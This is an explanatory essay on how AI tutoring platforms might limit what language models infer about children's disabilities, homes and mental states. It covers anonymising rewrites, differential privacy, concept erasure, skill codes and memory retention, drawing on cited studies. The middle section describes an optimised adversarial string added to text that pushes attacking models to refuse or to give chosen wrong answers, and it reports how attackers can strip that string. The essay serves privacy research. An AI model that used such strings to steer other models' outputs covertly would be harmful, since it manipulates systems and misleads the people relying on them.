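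Real essays can instead inflate a model's scores when writers state the trait. Suppose 25 of the 60 disabled pupils whom the model correctly flagged in the invented audit had written "I have dyslexia" or something similar. Without those essays, recall falls from 60% to 47% and precision from 40% to 28%. Auditors should remove disclosures or report them separately. SynthPAI instructed its models to avoid such statements and suggests that this partly explains its lower scores.

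No public test set seems to pair children's own messages to a tutor with verified disabilities, mental states or family circumstances. Zhang and colleagues' dialogues are synthetic and cover only whether the writer is a minor. Arif and colleagues wrote the children's questions in their test set themselves. They list several other recent tests, including MinorBench, Safe-Child-LLM and KORA, that mainly examine whether models respond safely to young people. The PERSUADE corpus contains persuasive essays by real pupils with recorded traits, but no tutoring conversations. The corpus is also public, so newer models may have trained on it.

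School records are also imperfect, because some children have dyslexia that nobody has diagnosed. If 30 of the 90 pupils counted as wrongly flagged in the invented audit had undiagnosed dyslexia, the model's true precision would be 60%, not 40%. The auditor could only find this out by assessing children who had not asked for it, and telling their families about the flags would turn a privacy audit into a screening programme.

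A school could avoid publishing labels by running the audit on its own computers and releasing only the totals. It should still ask parents for permission and explain the audit to the children in words they understand, because the audit produces the guesses that families might object to. The people running it should hide the individual guesses from teachers and delete them after checking the results, because otherwise the audit could leave 90 children with a wrong label.

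## Rewriting the child's text before the model reads it

An audit can only show what a tutoring system infers after the model has received children's text. A platform could instead change the text first to remove some clues to the child's sensitive traits.

The simplest method is masking, in which software finds names, addresses, dates and similar details and replaces them with asterisks or labels. In the passage about Tuesdays at nan's, masking might remove only "Tuesdays" and leave every other cue.

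*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see "this left shark thing" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but "left shark" refers to a moment in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled traits from the original text and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked the text.

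Masking had even less effect in a newer paper, *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026), which used 723 synthetic comments and GLM-5, a recent Chinese model, as the attacker. Masking the comments with Azure lowered GLM-5's accuracy from 62% to 61%, probably because the comments rarely state a trait outright, which leaves little to mask.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Staab and colleagues proposed adversarial anonymisation, which uses a model's skill at guessing to decide what to hide:

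1. One model reads the text, guesses each trait and explains which words it relied on.
2. Another model receives the text and those explanations, and rewrites the passages that gave the traits away.
3. The guessing model reads the new version, without seeing the earlier ones, and tries again.
4. The loop stops when it can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The rewriting model may delete details or make them more general, but it may not invent new ones. For example, the instructions that Yan and colleagues adapted from this work allow "my husband" to become "my partner" but not "my wife".

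After five rounds with GPT-4 in both roles, the attacker's accuracy fell to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without the explanations, five rounds protected the writers less than two rounds of the full loop. Human raters judged 93% of the loop's rewrites usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked texts. But the rewrites lost some meaning with each extra round, and the raters' average score for meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

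Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model will guess that they are a woman even after the rewrite has removed every direct sign of their gender. The loop also hid cities much better than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified 1.3% of cities but 46% of countries. Hiding the city matters more for a child, because a stranger can do more with it than with the country.

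These results say little about spelling, since Staab and colleagues concentrated on content and left out comparisons with tools that disguise writing style.

### Making the attacker wrong or unwilling

In February 2026, Yan and colleagues set a different goal for the defender, which is to make the attacking model's total score as low as possible. For each trait, the model gains one point for a correct guess, gets nothing for a wrong guess, and loses a fixed amount if it refuses to answer.

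The TRACE rewriting method gives the rewriting model two extra pieces of information: a list of the 10 or 30 words that Llama-2 draws on most heavily just before it answers, and a step-by-step account of the guess, with quotations from the text for each step.

A second method, RPS, adds a string of text to the writer's words without changing them. A program starts from a hand-written phrase and repeatedly replaces random pieces of it. It keeps the changes that make the attacking model more likely to begin its answer with "I", and then to continue with "cannot" or "apologize". This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used it only on open models. Qwen2.5 tended to start refusing and then answer anyway, so they searched instead for a string that pushed that model towards a particular wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

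The table gives the share of traits each model inferred correctly from synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

| Attacking model | No defence | Original loop | TRACE | Added string | TRACE and string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.7% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.2% | 23.1% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
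| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 49.7% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.5% | 22.1% | 18.9% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.6% | 27.1% | 25.1% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | – | – |

TRACE beat the original loop by less than four points on seven of the models and did slightly worse on GPT-4o. Its advantage was usually larger when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. The researchers also collected and labelled real Reddit comments, on which TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%, but judging by the percentages, they probably scored only about 70 traits.

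The success rates near zero overstate the protection, because they count a refusal as a failure even though an attacker can still guess after one. When Yan and colleagues replaced refusals with random guesses, the four Llama and DeepSeek models had success rates of 13% to 18% with the string alone. Always guessing the most common answer would probably work better than guessing at random.

A model scored the rewrites for meaning, readability and invented content. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, TRACE scored 87 out of 100 and the original loop scored 88. With GPT-3.5, TRACE scored 81 and the loop 92. Such scores can hide the loss of important details. In one example, a man in Montreal had written about his teenage love of Bond films and gadgets. The rewrite described "a person in a city" who liked "famous movies", without mentioning Bond, and the model's guess of his gender changed from male to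 female.

With the string added, the text scores about 98% for similarity because it still contains the original. But a tutor would also receive the string. Models in the experiments only had to infer traits, so the results don't show whether a model pushed to begin with "I cannot" would still help with fractions. Pushing a model towards a wrong answer is also a questionable way to protect a pupil, since a tutor might act on that answer.

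### An attacker who adapts

Much of the string's protection disappears once an attacker suspects it is there. Yan and colleagues tried two countermeasures. Cutting off the end of the text raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4%, though Llama-3.1-8B's rose only to 0.8%. Asking GPT-4o to remove odd-looking text beforehand raised accuracy to 23.6% for Llama-2-7B and 33.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both of these figures are still well below the accuracy without any defence.

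An attacker can also switch to a different model. A string optimised against three Llama models at once kept accuracy below 7% on those three and on two small Llama models not used in the search. This result is encouraging, but someone who obtains saved transcripts can try any model, including ones released years later.

Removing a cue should protect the writer against stronger attackers better than disguising it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested this by training a rewriting model in two ways. When they penalised the model only for the attacker's correct guesses, it learned to reword cues just enough to fool the fairly weak attacker used in training. A stronger attacker then recovered many of the cues and correctly inferred 43% of the traits in a harder set of texts. When they penalised the model for any confident guess, right or wrong, the stronger attacker correctly inferred 38%.

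### Rewriting on the child's own device

To hide a child's traits from one company, a platform that runs the loop on a commercial model has to send the unedited text to another company, or to a second model at the first company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh avoid this with GRASP, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that guesses the traits, rewrites the text and checks the result on the user's machine.

| | Original text | Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | GRASP, best balance | GRASP, most private |
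|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight traits inferred | 62.0% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Age | 76.2% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Location | 47.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Income | 56.1% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.6% |
| Meaning kept, out of 100 | 100 | 76 | 61 | 42 |

Location is easy to hide because a model usually infers it from a few words. Rewriting hardly changed how often the model guessed income correctly, perhaps because the most common bracket is often the right guess whatever the text contains. At the most private setting, the judge gave the rewrites 98 out of 100 for readability but 42 for preserving meaning, so a tutor could receive a fluent question that differs from the one the child asked.

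Each full round took about 14 seconds, and GRASP can run up to five, so a child might wait more than a minute before the tutor received the message. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn that GRASP would need retraining to hide other traits, such as health.

A more promising idea for teaching is to keep whatever the writer's purpose requires. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model work out why someone is writing, list the cues to each trait, and remove only those that the purpose doesn't need. On synthetic comments, this kept more of the meaning than the original loop (0.98 against 0.85) but let the attacker infer more traits (41% against 33%). On Reddit comments, it kept more of the meaning and hid traits slightly better. The purposes it recognises are social, such as expressing oneself or sharing information, so a version for schools would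 have to identify what a spelling lesson needs.

### Random noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy offers something that the loop can't, a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn. A rewriting program meets the standard if, for any two original texts x and y and any rewrite z:

P(z | x) ≤ e^ε × P(z | y)

Seeing the rewrite can therefore multiply an attacker's odds that the original was x and not y by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε (epsilon) is 0.1, so the attacker learns almost nothing, but it is about 22,000 when ε is 10. The program meets the limit by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (*Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, 2026) explain that the real leakage may be far below the limit. They also explain that the same ε can mean different things in different programs, because some protect single words and others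 protect whole sentences.

Short messages tend to lose their meaning even when there is too little noise to protect privacy much. In *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023), a sentence about a slow but worthwhile computer game kept its meaning at an ε of 2,500. At 750 it had become a remark about "kitty racing", although the guarantee was still very weak, since its bound, e^750, is a number with 326 digits. Noise does less damage when someone analyses many texts together. In *With Privacy, Size Matters*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) trained a program to sort rewritten news articles by subject, and its score rose from 53% to 58% as the number of articles grew from 12,000 to 120,000. A tutor has to answer one message, and if the noise changes a number in "is it 3/4", nothing else in the message can correct it. Writing more might not help, since Meisenbacher,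 Chevli and Matthes (2025) note in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* that usable text is even harder to produce from longer documents.

### Asking people to protect themselves

If software struggles, a school might teach pupils to watch what they write. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well adults can do this. The researchers showed 240 people in the US four short synthetic comments each. Every comment allowed a model to infer one of eight traits. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. The researchers then told them which trait a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent this.

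Participants recognised the trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (68%) and worst on occupation (22%). People who often used chatbots did no better than people who rarely used them.

Only 28% of participants' rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's with the same information. In comments where Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal details, found something, its rewrites worked 24% of the time when it replaced the details with labels and 12% when it made them vaguer. One participant changed "MBA" to "my degree", which worked. Another tried to hide that the writer drove a taxi by changing "driving them around" to "gave them rides", but the rewrite failed.

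Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Rewording was the most common strategy and worked 37% of the time, while deleting or generalising the cue worked about two-thirds of the time. They had picked similar numbers of successes and failures where they could, so these rates overstate how often rewrites work in general, but they suggest that deleting or generalising a cue works better than rewording it.

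The participants had several advantages over a child doing homework. They were adults, nearly three-quarters had at least a four-year degree, they knew the study was about privacy, and they were told which trait to hide. No children took part, but a ten-year-old without that help can't reasonably be expected to do better. Writers also can't spot some of the cues they leave, such as a misspelling like "becuase", which a child usually thinks is correct.

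### The tram and the spelling

Nobody seems to have published a test of these defences on children's own writing. Here is what a cautious rewrite might do to the passage about Tuesdays:

> Sometimes I go to a relative's house. We go out and I do my homework. I found it hard to read, so I drew a picture instead.

| Change | Trait it helps to hide | What the tutor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the tram | Location | Nothing |
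| Removes mum's night shifts and the café | Family circumstances, location | Usually nothing, though they may explain unfinished work |
| Corrects "becuase", "homwork", "insted" and "dint", or removes them | Disability, age | The spelling mistakes it should teach from |
| Changes "drawed" to "drew" | First language, age | A chance to teach an irregular verb |
| Replaces the moving words with "hard to read" | Disability | The detail that might lead someone to check the child's eyesight |
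| Removes the lack of sleep | Mental state | A reason to ask whether the child is all right |

Changing the tram to a bus is an easy decision, because the story works just as well and no lesson depends on it. Deciding whether to correct the spelling is much harder, because the misspellings that may be a sign of dyslexia are also the material for a writing lesson. If the child wants help with fractions, the platform can correct every word without affecting the lesson. But if the child wants help with writing, correcting the text leaves the tutor with no misspellings to work on, and the tutor may praise spelling that the child didn't produce.

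Sending the model the corrected text with a list of the mistakes wouldn't solve this, because the list would reveal the pattern even more clearly. A sensible alternative would be for the child to correct the mistakes with a simple spellchecker on their device, then send only the corrected text to the language model for help with the story. But spellcheckers are poor at explaining why a word is spelled as it is. If the school also kept only the corrected version, a teacher who might have recognised dyslexia from the errors would never see them.

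When marking essays, language models have taken points off for non-native phrasing even when told to ignore it, so correcting the English first might give some children a fairer mark for their argument. This wouldn't work for marking the English itself, and if the rewrite improved or weakened the argument, the mark would no longer reflect the child's own reasoning.

Removing "I dint sleep much" could hide a sign that the child needs help, as well as a spelling mistake to correct. A platform that checks for signs of danger would have to check the original words before any rewriting, so at least one system would still read everything the child wrote.

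## Limiting what the tutor infers and uses

A writing tutor has to detect that a child typed "insted", but it doesn't have to infer why. To plan the next lesson, it needs information about which skills the child has, which errors recur and which explanations have helped. A teacher could check all of this against the child's work.

A tutor can meet a learning need, such as practice with the vowel pairs "ea" and "au", without knowing whether the child is dyslexic. Dyslexia is a trait that might explain the need. The tutor can tell from the next few exercises whether the child still needs the practice, but not whether the child is dyslexic.

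| What the tutor sees | Learning need | Trait it might infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Becuase", "insted" | Practise vowel pairs | Dyslexia |
| "Drawed" | Practise irregular past tenses | A first language other than English |
| Unfinished homework | Set shorter tasks | Anxiety, or no quiet room at home |
| A right answer only after a diagram | Use diagrams again | Low ability |

A description that doesn't name a sensitive trait can still affect feedback much as naming the trait would. When Tan and colleagues told models that a pupil had a learning disability, words such as "easier", "shorter" and "simpler" became more common in the feedback, and "reasoning" and "analysis" became rarer. When told only that the pupil "does not meet academic standards", the models commented more on spelling, grammar and errors, and less on depth or potential, than they did for a supposed high achiever. Replacing "dyslexic"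 with "weak writer" in a note about the pupil would therefore be a poor solution, and it would be more useful to name the skill to practise.

### Instructions and training

The simplest way to limit inference is to tell the model not to state or assume anything about the child's traits. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, tested an instruction like this on 300 simulated users, whose 24 traits came from American census records and included disability and income. Each user talked to an assistant in 80 sessions. Only one of the assistant's two versions could read summaries of earlier sessions. A model then tried to infer each user's traits from all the summaries.

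The assistant with memory gave better replies, but by the later sessions its summaries also revealed more. About 38% of its replies carried forward something from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. A tutor might do this by saying "since your mum works nights". Users mostly confirmed such remarks or did not challenge them, and the summaries then recorded them, including some of the assistant's own guesses. Telling the assistant not to state or presuppose traits reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. Filtering or anonymising what users said lost much of that improvement.

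The instruction worked by changing the conversation, so its success is not evidence that the model stopped inferring traits. The users were models playing adults. In a pilot with eight real people, the model again inferred more traits about every participant when it had memory, but no children took part.

Instructions seem to work less well against cues already in the conversation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user's messages contained cues to race, gender or age, such as a question about playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. Cues that the user was a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested. Telling models to ignore demographics did little to reduce the effect of such cues,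 and sometimes increased it with Mistral 7B. Instructions failed in a similar way in the essay-marking experiment described earlier.

Training a model not to mention the traits it infers could spare a child an unwelcome remark. But as with the refusals described earlier, the model may still infer a trait and change the lesson because of it.

### Erasing a trait from internal activity

Concept erasure removes information about a trait from a model's internal activity, so that later stages of the calculation can't easily use it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced the standard linear method. It starts with texts that someone has labelled with the trait, and records the model's activity for each text as a list of numbers. Then it takes three steps:

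1. It rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. It finds the direction that correlates with the trait and removes it.
3. It reverses the rescaling.

As a formula, the edited activity is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is the activity for one text, μ is the average over all the texts, W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and P picks out the direction to remove. For a yes-or-no trait, this removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands. No other edit of this general form removes the correlation while changing the activity less, measured by average squared distance.

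After the edit, the average activity is the same for texts with the trait and texts without it. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a text's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues proved that no such classifier can do better than giving every text the same answer if and only if the averages are equal. The proof covers the error measures that researchers normally use to train linear classifiers, and it applies to the data that the eraser was fitted on.

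Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose one number in the activity is always 0 for children without dyslexia, and is either −2 or 2, equally often, for children with it. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give that number no weight, but a program that squared the number would separate the groups perfectly.

Non-linear classifiers can recover much of the information that erasure is meant to remove. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to image models' internal activations for photographs of faces. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so chance is 0.5. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 on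 new ones. Language models are also non-linear, so their later layers might recover a trait erased from an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues therefore also describe a way to repeat the erasure at every layer.

Some erasure methods aim to stop even non-linear classifiers from recovering a trait from a model's internal activity. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that earlier methods still leaked information about the trait, and that stronger erasure removes less of the other information when the original model keeps different kinds of information more separate. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to edit the activity and another to rebuild the original from the edited version plus the trait's label. A penalty reduces the information about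 the trait in the edited version, while training the second network to rebuild the original helps preserve the rest. On short biographies processed by BERT, this reduced the accuracy of guessing gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% and 61% with two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method.

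Linear erasure reduced accuracy on profession less on the same kind of biographies, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the activity left after erasure, the gap rose to 0.158. A component trained after erasure can apparently relearn much of the bias.

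Erasure harms performance much more when the model relies on the erased information. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. Its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions made no difference. A writing tutor might similarly perform worse if erasing information about dyslexia also removed what the model uses to recognise spelling patterns.

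In their film experiment, Yan, Wu and Le removed a cue's average effect on the model's internal activity while it wrote its reply. With Qwen3-8B, this reduced the cue's influence up to nine times as much as the instruction to ignore demographics did. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. However, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B also reduced age-related recommendations, and the researchers didn't check whether a probe could still detect the traits. They warn that suppressing age cues may remove adaptations that protect children.

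None of these experiments involved a tutor. Fitting an eraser for dyslexia would also require collecting labelled writing by dyslexic children, which creates its own privacy risk. A platform that rents another company's model usually can't edit that model's internal activity.

### A separate error analyser

A platform has more control over what it sends to the model. An error analyser could read the child's text, match the mistakes to a fixed list of skills, and pass on only the codes for those skills. The tutor might receive "vowel pairs", "silent e", "contractions" and "irregular past tense" from the passage about Tuesdays at nan's, but it would not receive the details about the tram, the night shifts or the poor sleep.

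Tutoring software already estimates which concepts a pupil has mastered. *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) describes this process, called cognitive diagnosis, as a foundation of such systems. *ITAS* (2026) presents a tutoring system that replaces students' identities with pseudonyms before its assistant for instructors receives their records, so the assistant can't look up who they are. The paper also warns that what students ask, or admit they don't understand, can identify them even without a name. Codes from a fixed list are less likely to do so than a written summary, which can include anything.

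The analyser still reads everything the child writes. A small program that only compares words with their correct spellings could run on the child's device and infer little about the child's home, but a language model doing the same job could infer anything the tutor might have. The tutor also has no text to check against if the analyser misclassifies an error.

Sending the tutor only codes, and not the child's text, suits spelling and arithmetic better than essays, because the tutor can't ask about details in a child's story or help with an argument it hasn't read. The platform could send the text for tasks that require it and codes for everything else.

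### What a skill code gives away

Even a perfect analyser would reveal something about dyslexia. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils are dyslexic, and 80% of the dyslexic pupils and 15% of the others need practice with vowel pairs. The analyser sends the "vowel pairs" code for 80 dyslexic pupils and 135 others. Since 80 of those 215 pupils are dyslexic, the code raises the probability that a pupil is dyslexic from 10% to 37%. For a pupil without the code, the probability falls to about 2.5%.

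Several codes together can reveal much more than one. If a second code had the same rates and were independent of the first, a pupil with both would have a 76% chance of being dyslexic. Real spelling skills overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a tutor should still receive only the codes it needs for the current exercise.

The platform can reduce the leakage by making the code less informative. It could send a broader code, such as "spelling", which might apply to 90% of dyslexic pupils and 40% of the others. It could also add noise, for example by flipping the code for one in five pupils, chosen at random.

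| What the tutor uses | Probability of dyslexia if the code is present | Effect on teaching |
|---|---|---|
| "Vowel pairs" | 37% | Practice goes to the 215 pupils who need it |
| "Spelling" | 20% | 450 pupils get general spelling practice |
| "Vowel pairs", reversed for one in five | 21% | 43 pupils miss practice they need, and 157 get practice they don't |
| No code, same lesson for everyone | 10% | Nobody's lesson reflects their errors |

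Unless the need is equally common in both groups, leakage reaches zero only in the last row, where the tutor ignores the need. As with rewriting, noise does less harm when someone combines many results, which is how the cognitive diagnosis paper uses it.

He and colleagues proved a general version of this limit for linear erasure. They separate what the permitted information reveals about a trait from what the rest of the data reveals. In the example, the permitted information is the vowel-pairs code. Ranking pupils by this code alone would place a random dyslexic pupil above a random non-dyslexic pupil 82.5% of the time, counting ties as half. A well-designed system can't lower that figure without damaging the code, but it can try to stop the tutor from inferring anything more about dyslexia from the rest of the child's text.

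Erasing dyslexia across all pupils, by contrast, forces dyslexic pupils and other pupils to have the same average score for needing vowel practice. Suppose needing practice adds one point to a pupil's score, and the averages before erasure are 0.80 for dyslexic pupils and 0.15 for the others. To equalise the averages without changing how much a need adds, erasure has to lower every dyslexic pupil's score by 0.65 relative to the others. A dyslexic pupil who needs practice would then score 0.35, compared with 1 for another pupil with the same need. A carefully chosen cutoff could still identify both pupils, but if the scores were noisy, the tutor would be more likely to overlook the dyslexic one.

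Something like this happened with chest X-rays. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive trait was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE lowered a linear reader's score on the task from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with tubes than in those without. He and colleagues then removed only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. The linear reader's score on the task rose back to 0.865, and among patients with the same diagnosis, tubes were no easier to detect than after LEACE. A non-linear reader could still detect tubes fairly well after either method, scoring about 0.77.

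The equivalent for a tutor would be to remove the signs that distinguish dyslexic pupils from others with the same learning needs. That seems a better target than making dyslexic pupils indistinguishable from all other pupils, though nobody appears to have tested it on children's writing.

### Memory and retention

Without memory, a tutor can't combine weak cues from different days. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on synthetic conversations that together linked a user to a service, a place and a time, though no single session did. Models made such links with every system. Checking each session separately for sensitive statements would not have prevented this.

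A tutor that keeps no memory between sessions can't draw on which explanation worked last week, and pupils can exploit the missing memory. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, point out that a pupil can get a full solution by opening a new session and asking about the same problem with different numbers. Their defence keeps a record, for each pupil, of the solution steps the tutor has already revealed. In tests on 60 problems, it cut this leakage from 58% to 8% with one small language model and from 100% to 18% with another. Simulated honest learners still completed 98% of the problems. The record must be linked to the same pupil across sessions, but it doesn't need to contain anything about their home or health.

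Some platforms could divide memory into sections instead of switching it off. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found that this reduced leakage between areas of a user's life by 8% on average across seven models, compared with giving the model everything. Because the reduction is small, a tutor would do better not to store details about a child's home at all.

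Switching off memory doesn't delete the records. In Kaneko and colleagues' study, an assistant without memory still left summaries from which a model could infer users' traits, so a platform also has to set a retention period. It could delete the child's text as soon as safeguarding rules allow, and keep each skill code only until the child has mastered the skill or the school year ends. With a shorter retention period, a teacher can't look as far back for a pattern.

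### Age and crisis checks

A school's tutor can assume that every pupil is a child, so it doesn't need to estimate age. A general chatbot may need to, but a defined trigger, like the one described earlier, can keep it from doing so in every conversation. Checks for danger need a much broader trigger, because a missed sign could leave a child without help.

When a check finds something, the platform shouldn't just add the result to the tutor's prompt and tell the tutor not to mention it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models random selections of facts about a user, then tried to work out from the models' replies which facts were in the prompt. They sometimes succeeded even when the reply never discussed the fact. A note such as "possible self-harm" might change a tutor's tone enough for a sibling reading the screen to notice, and it might also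 affect the teaching.

It would be safer for a separate system to alert a trained adult and show the child a fixed message about where to get help. That system must also be able to pause the lesson, because a tutor that hasn't received the alert might respond to a frightened child with another fractions problem. The platform can adjust for a child's age with content rules outside the teaching model, for example by blocking certain topics.

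This separation keeps the official result from the tutor, but the tutor may have read the same messages and made its own inference. The separation therefore works best when the analyser passes on only the information needed for the lesson.

### What personalisation adds

Nobody seems to have measured how much children's learning suffers when a tutor stops using their traits. The experiments above measured other outcomes, such as how well a classifier identified professions or how helpful another model rated a reply.

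The evidence that tutoring should adapt to pupils is much better. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) summarises research in which teaching that adapts to a pupil's changing knowledge produces consistent gains, although they shrink when schools adopt tutoring on a large scale and use standardised tests. It also notes that in much of the work on language model tutors, researchers assume that giving the tutor information about the learner will improve the teaching, without checking whether it changes the tutor's plans.

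*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 770 high school students, which suggests that much of the benefit of personalised tutoring may not require knowing who the pupil is. The system personalised the order of the practice problems but not the chatbot, and it raised scores on an end-of-term exam by 0.15 standard deviations without extra teaching time. The students were learning introductory Python, so the result may not apply to a nine-year-old learning to spell.

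These findings favour a tutor that tracks skills closely and ignores the possible causes of a child's difficulties. The best objection is that the cause sometimes affects how a child should be taught. A child whose spelling problems come from dyslexia may need a different teaching method, and a tutor that tracks only vowel pairs might set the same kind of exercise for months. The tutor could catch some of these cases by telling the teacher when three different explanations have failed, and the teacher could then decide whether to suggest an assessment.

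### Testing teaching and inference together

A company could make its tutor look very private by making it useless, or very effective by letting it infer everything. A fair test would measure both in the same trial. Researchers could randomly assign pupils to a tutor that reads their full text, a tutor that receives only skill codes, or a tutor that gives everyone the same lessons. They would then compare three outcomes:

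- how much pupils improve on a test that they take some weeks later without the tutor
- how many recurring errors the tutor finds and addresses, judged against a teacher's marking
- how each version performs on the five inference measures described earlier

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) shows why the trial needs to follow the whole process. The review looks for studies in which the tutor models the pupil's knowledge, adapts its teaching to that model, and follows an explicit teaching policy, and in which the outcome is measured. Several of the studies it covers measured outcomes but had no explicit model of the pupil, so they can't show whether such a model helps.

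The trial should also report results for each group, because restricting the tutor may hurt disabled pupils most. Suppose two versions each teach 100 dyslexic pupils and 900 others, with these invented gains in test points:

| | Tutor with full text | Tutor with skill codes only |
|---|---|---|
| Dyslexic pupils | 8 | 3 |
| Other pupils | 6 | 6 |
| All pupils | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Dyslexic pupils lose more than half of their gain and the rest lose nothing, so the average falls by only half a point, and a company looking only at the average might accept that loss for the sake of privacy. Limiting the tutor could instead help pupils if the full-text tutor guesses that they are dyslexic and gives them work that is too easy.

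Finding such differences takes a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly 700 pupils in each arm. If 10% of pupils are dyslexic, the trial would need about 7,000 in each arm to detect the same effect among dyslexic pupils alone. Adjusting for earlier test scores or recruiting a higher proportion of dyslexic pupils would lower these numbers.

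### Needs that families declare

Some children and parents will want the tutor to know about a disability, and a platform that ignored this information would deny them help they had asked for. A declaration is also more reliable than most guesses, and the family can withdraw it. But declaring a trait can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), telling chatbots that a user was autistic significantly changed their advice in 36 of 72 combinations of stereotype and model. The changed advice often favoured avoidance, such as declining a social event or staying home instead of going on a date.

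A platform can reduce this risk by letting families state a child's needs instead of a diagnosis. A child could ask to hear instructions read aloud, see fewer questions at once or have more time. If a parent enters "dyslexia", the platform could ask what help the child wants and send only those settings to the tutor. The child should still be able to talk about being dyslexic without the tutor assuming that dyslexia causes every later mistake.

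Families also need to see and correct what the platform keeps. Users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted direct control over what a chatbot stored, and struggled most with information it had inferred rather than been told. A page listing the child's skill codes and chosen settings would be short enough for a parent to read. An older child should be able to change some settings without a parent's approval, especially if asking would reveal something the child wants to keep private.

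A tutor must not treat a child's refusal to disclose a trait as evidence of that trait. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, users with a disability refused to discuss disability more often than other users did, and a refusal made the model more likely to guess that the user had a disability. A tutor that asks "Do you have a disability?" and records "prefers not to say" could lead to the same inference.

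If the tutor offers every child the same options, it doesn't need to work out which children have a condition such as dyslexia, and each child's choices reveal less. Suppose 10% of pupils are dyslexic and 60% of them choose to hear text read aloud. If only 5% of the other pupils choose it, perhaps because the option is hidden in a disability menu, a child who uses it has a 57% chance of being dyslexic. If the option is on every page and 30% of the other pupils use it, the chance is 18%.
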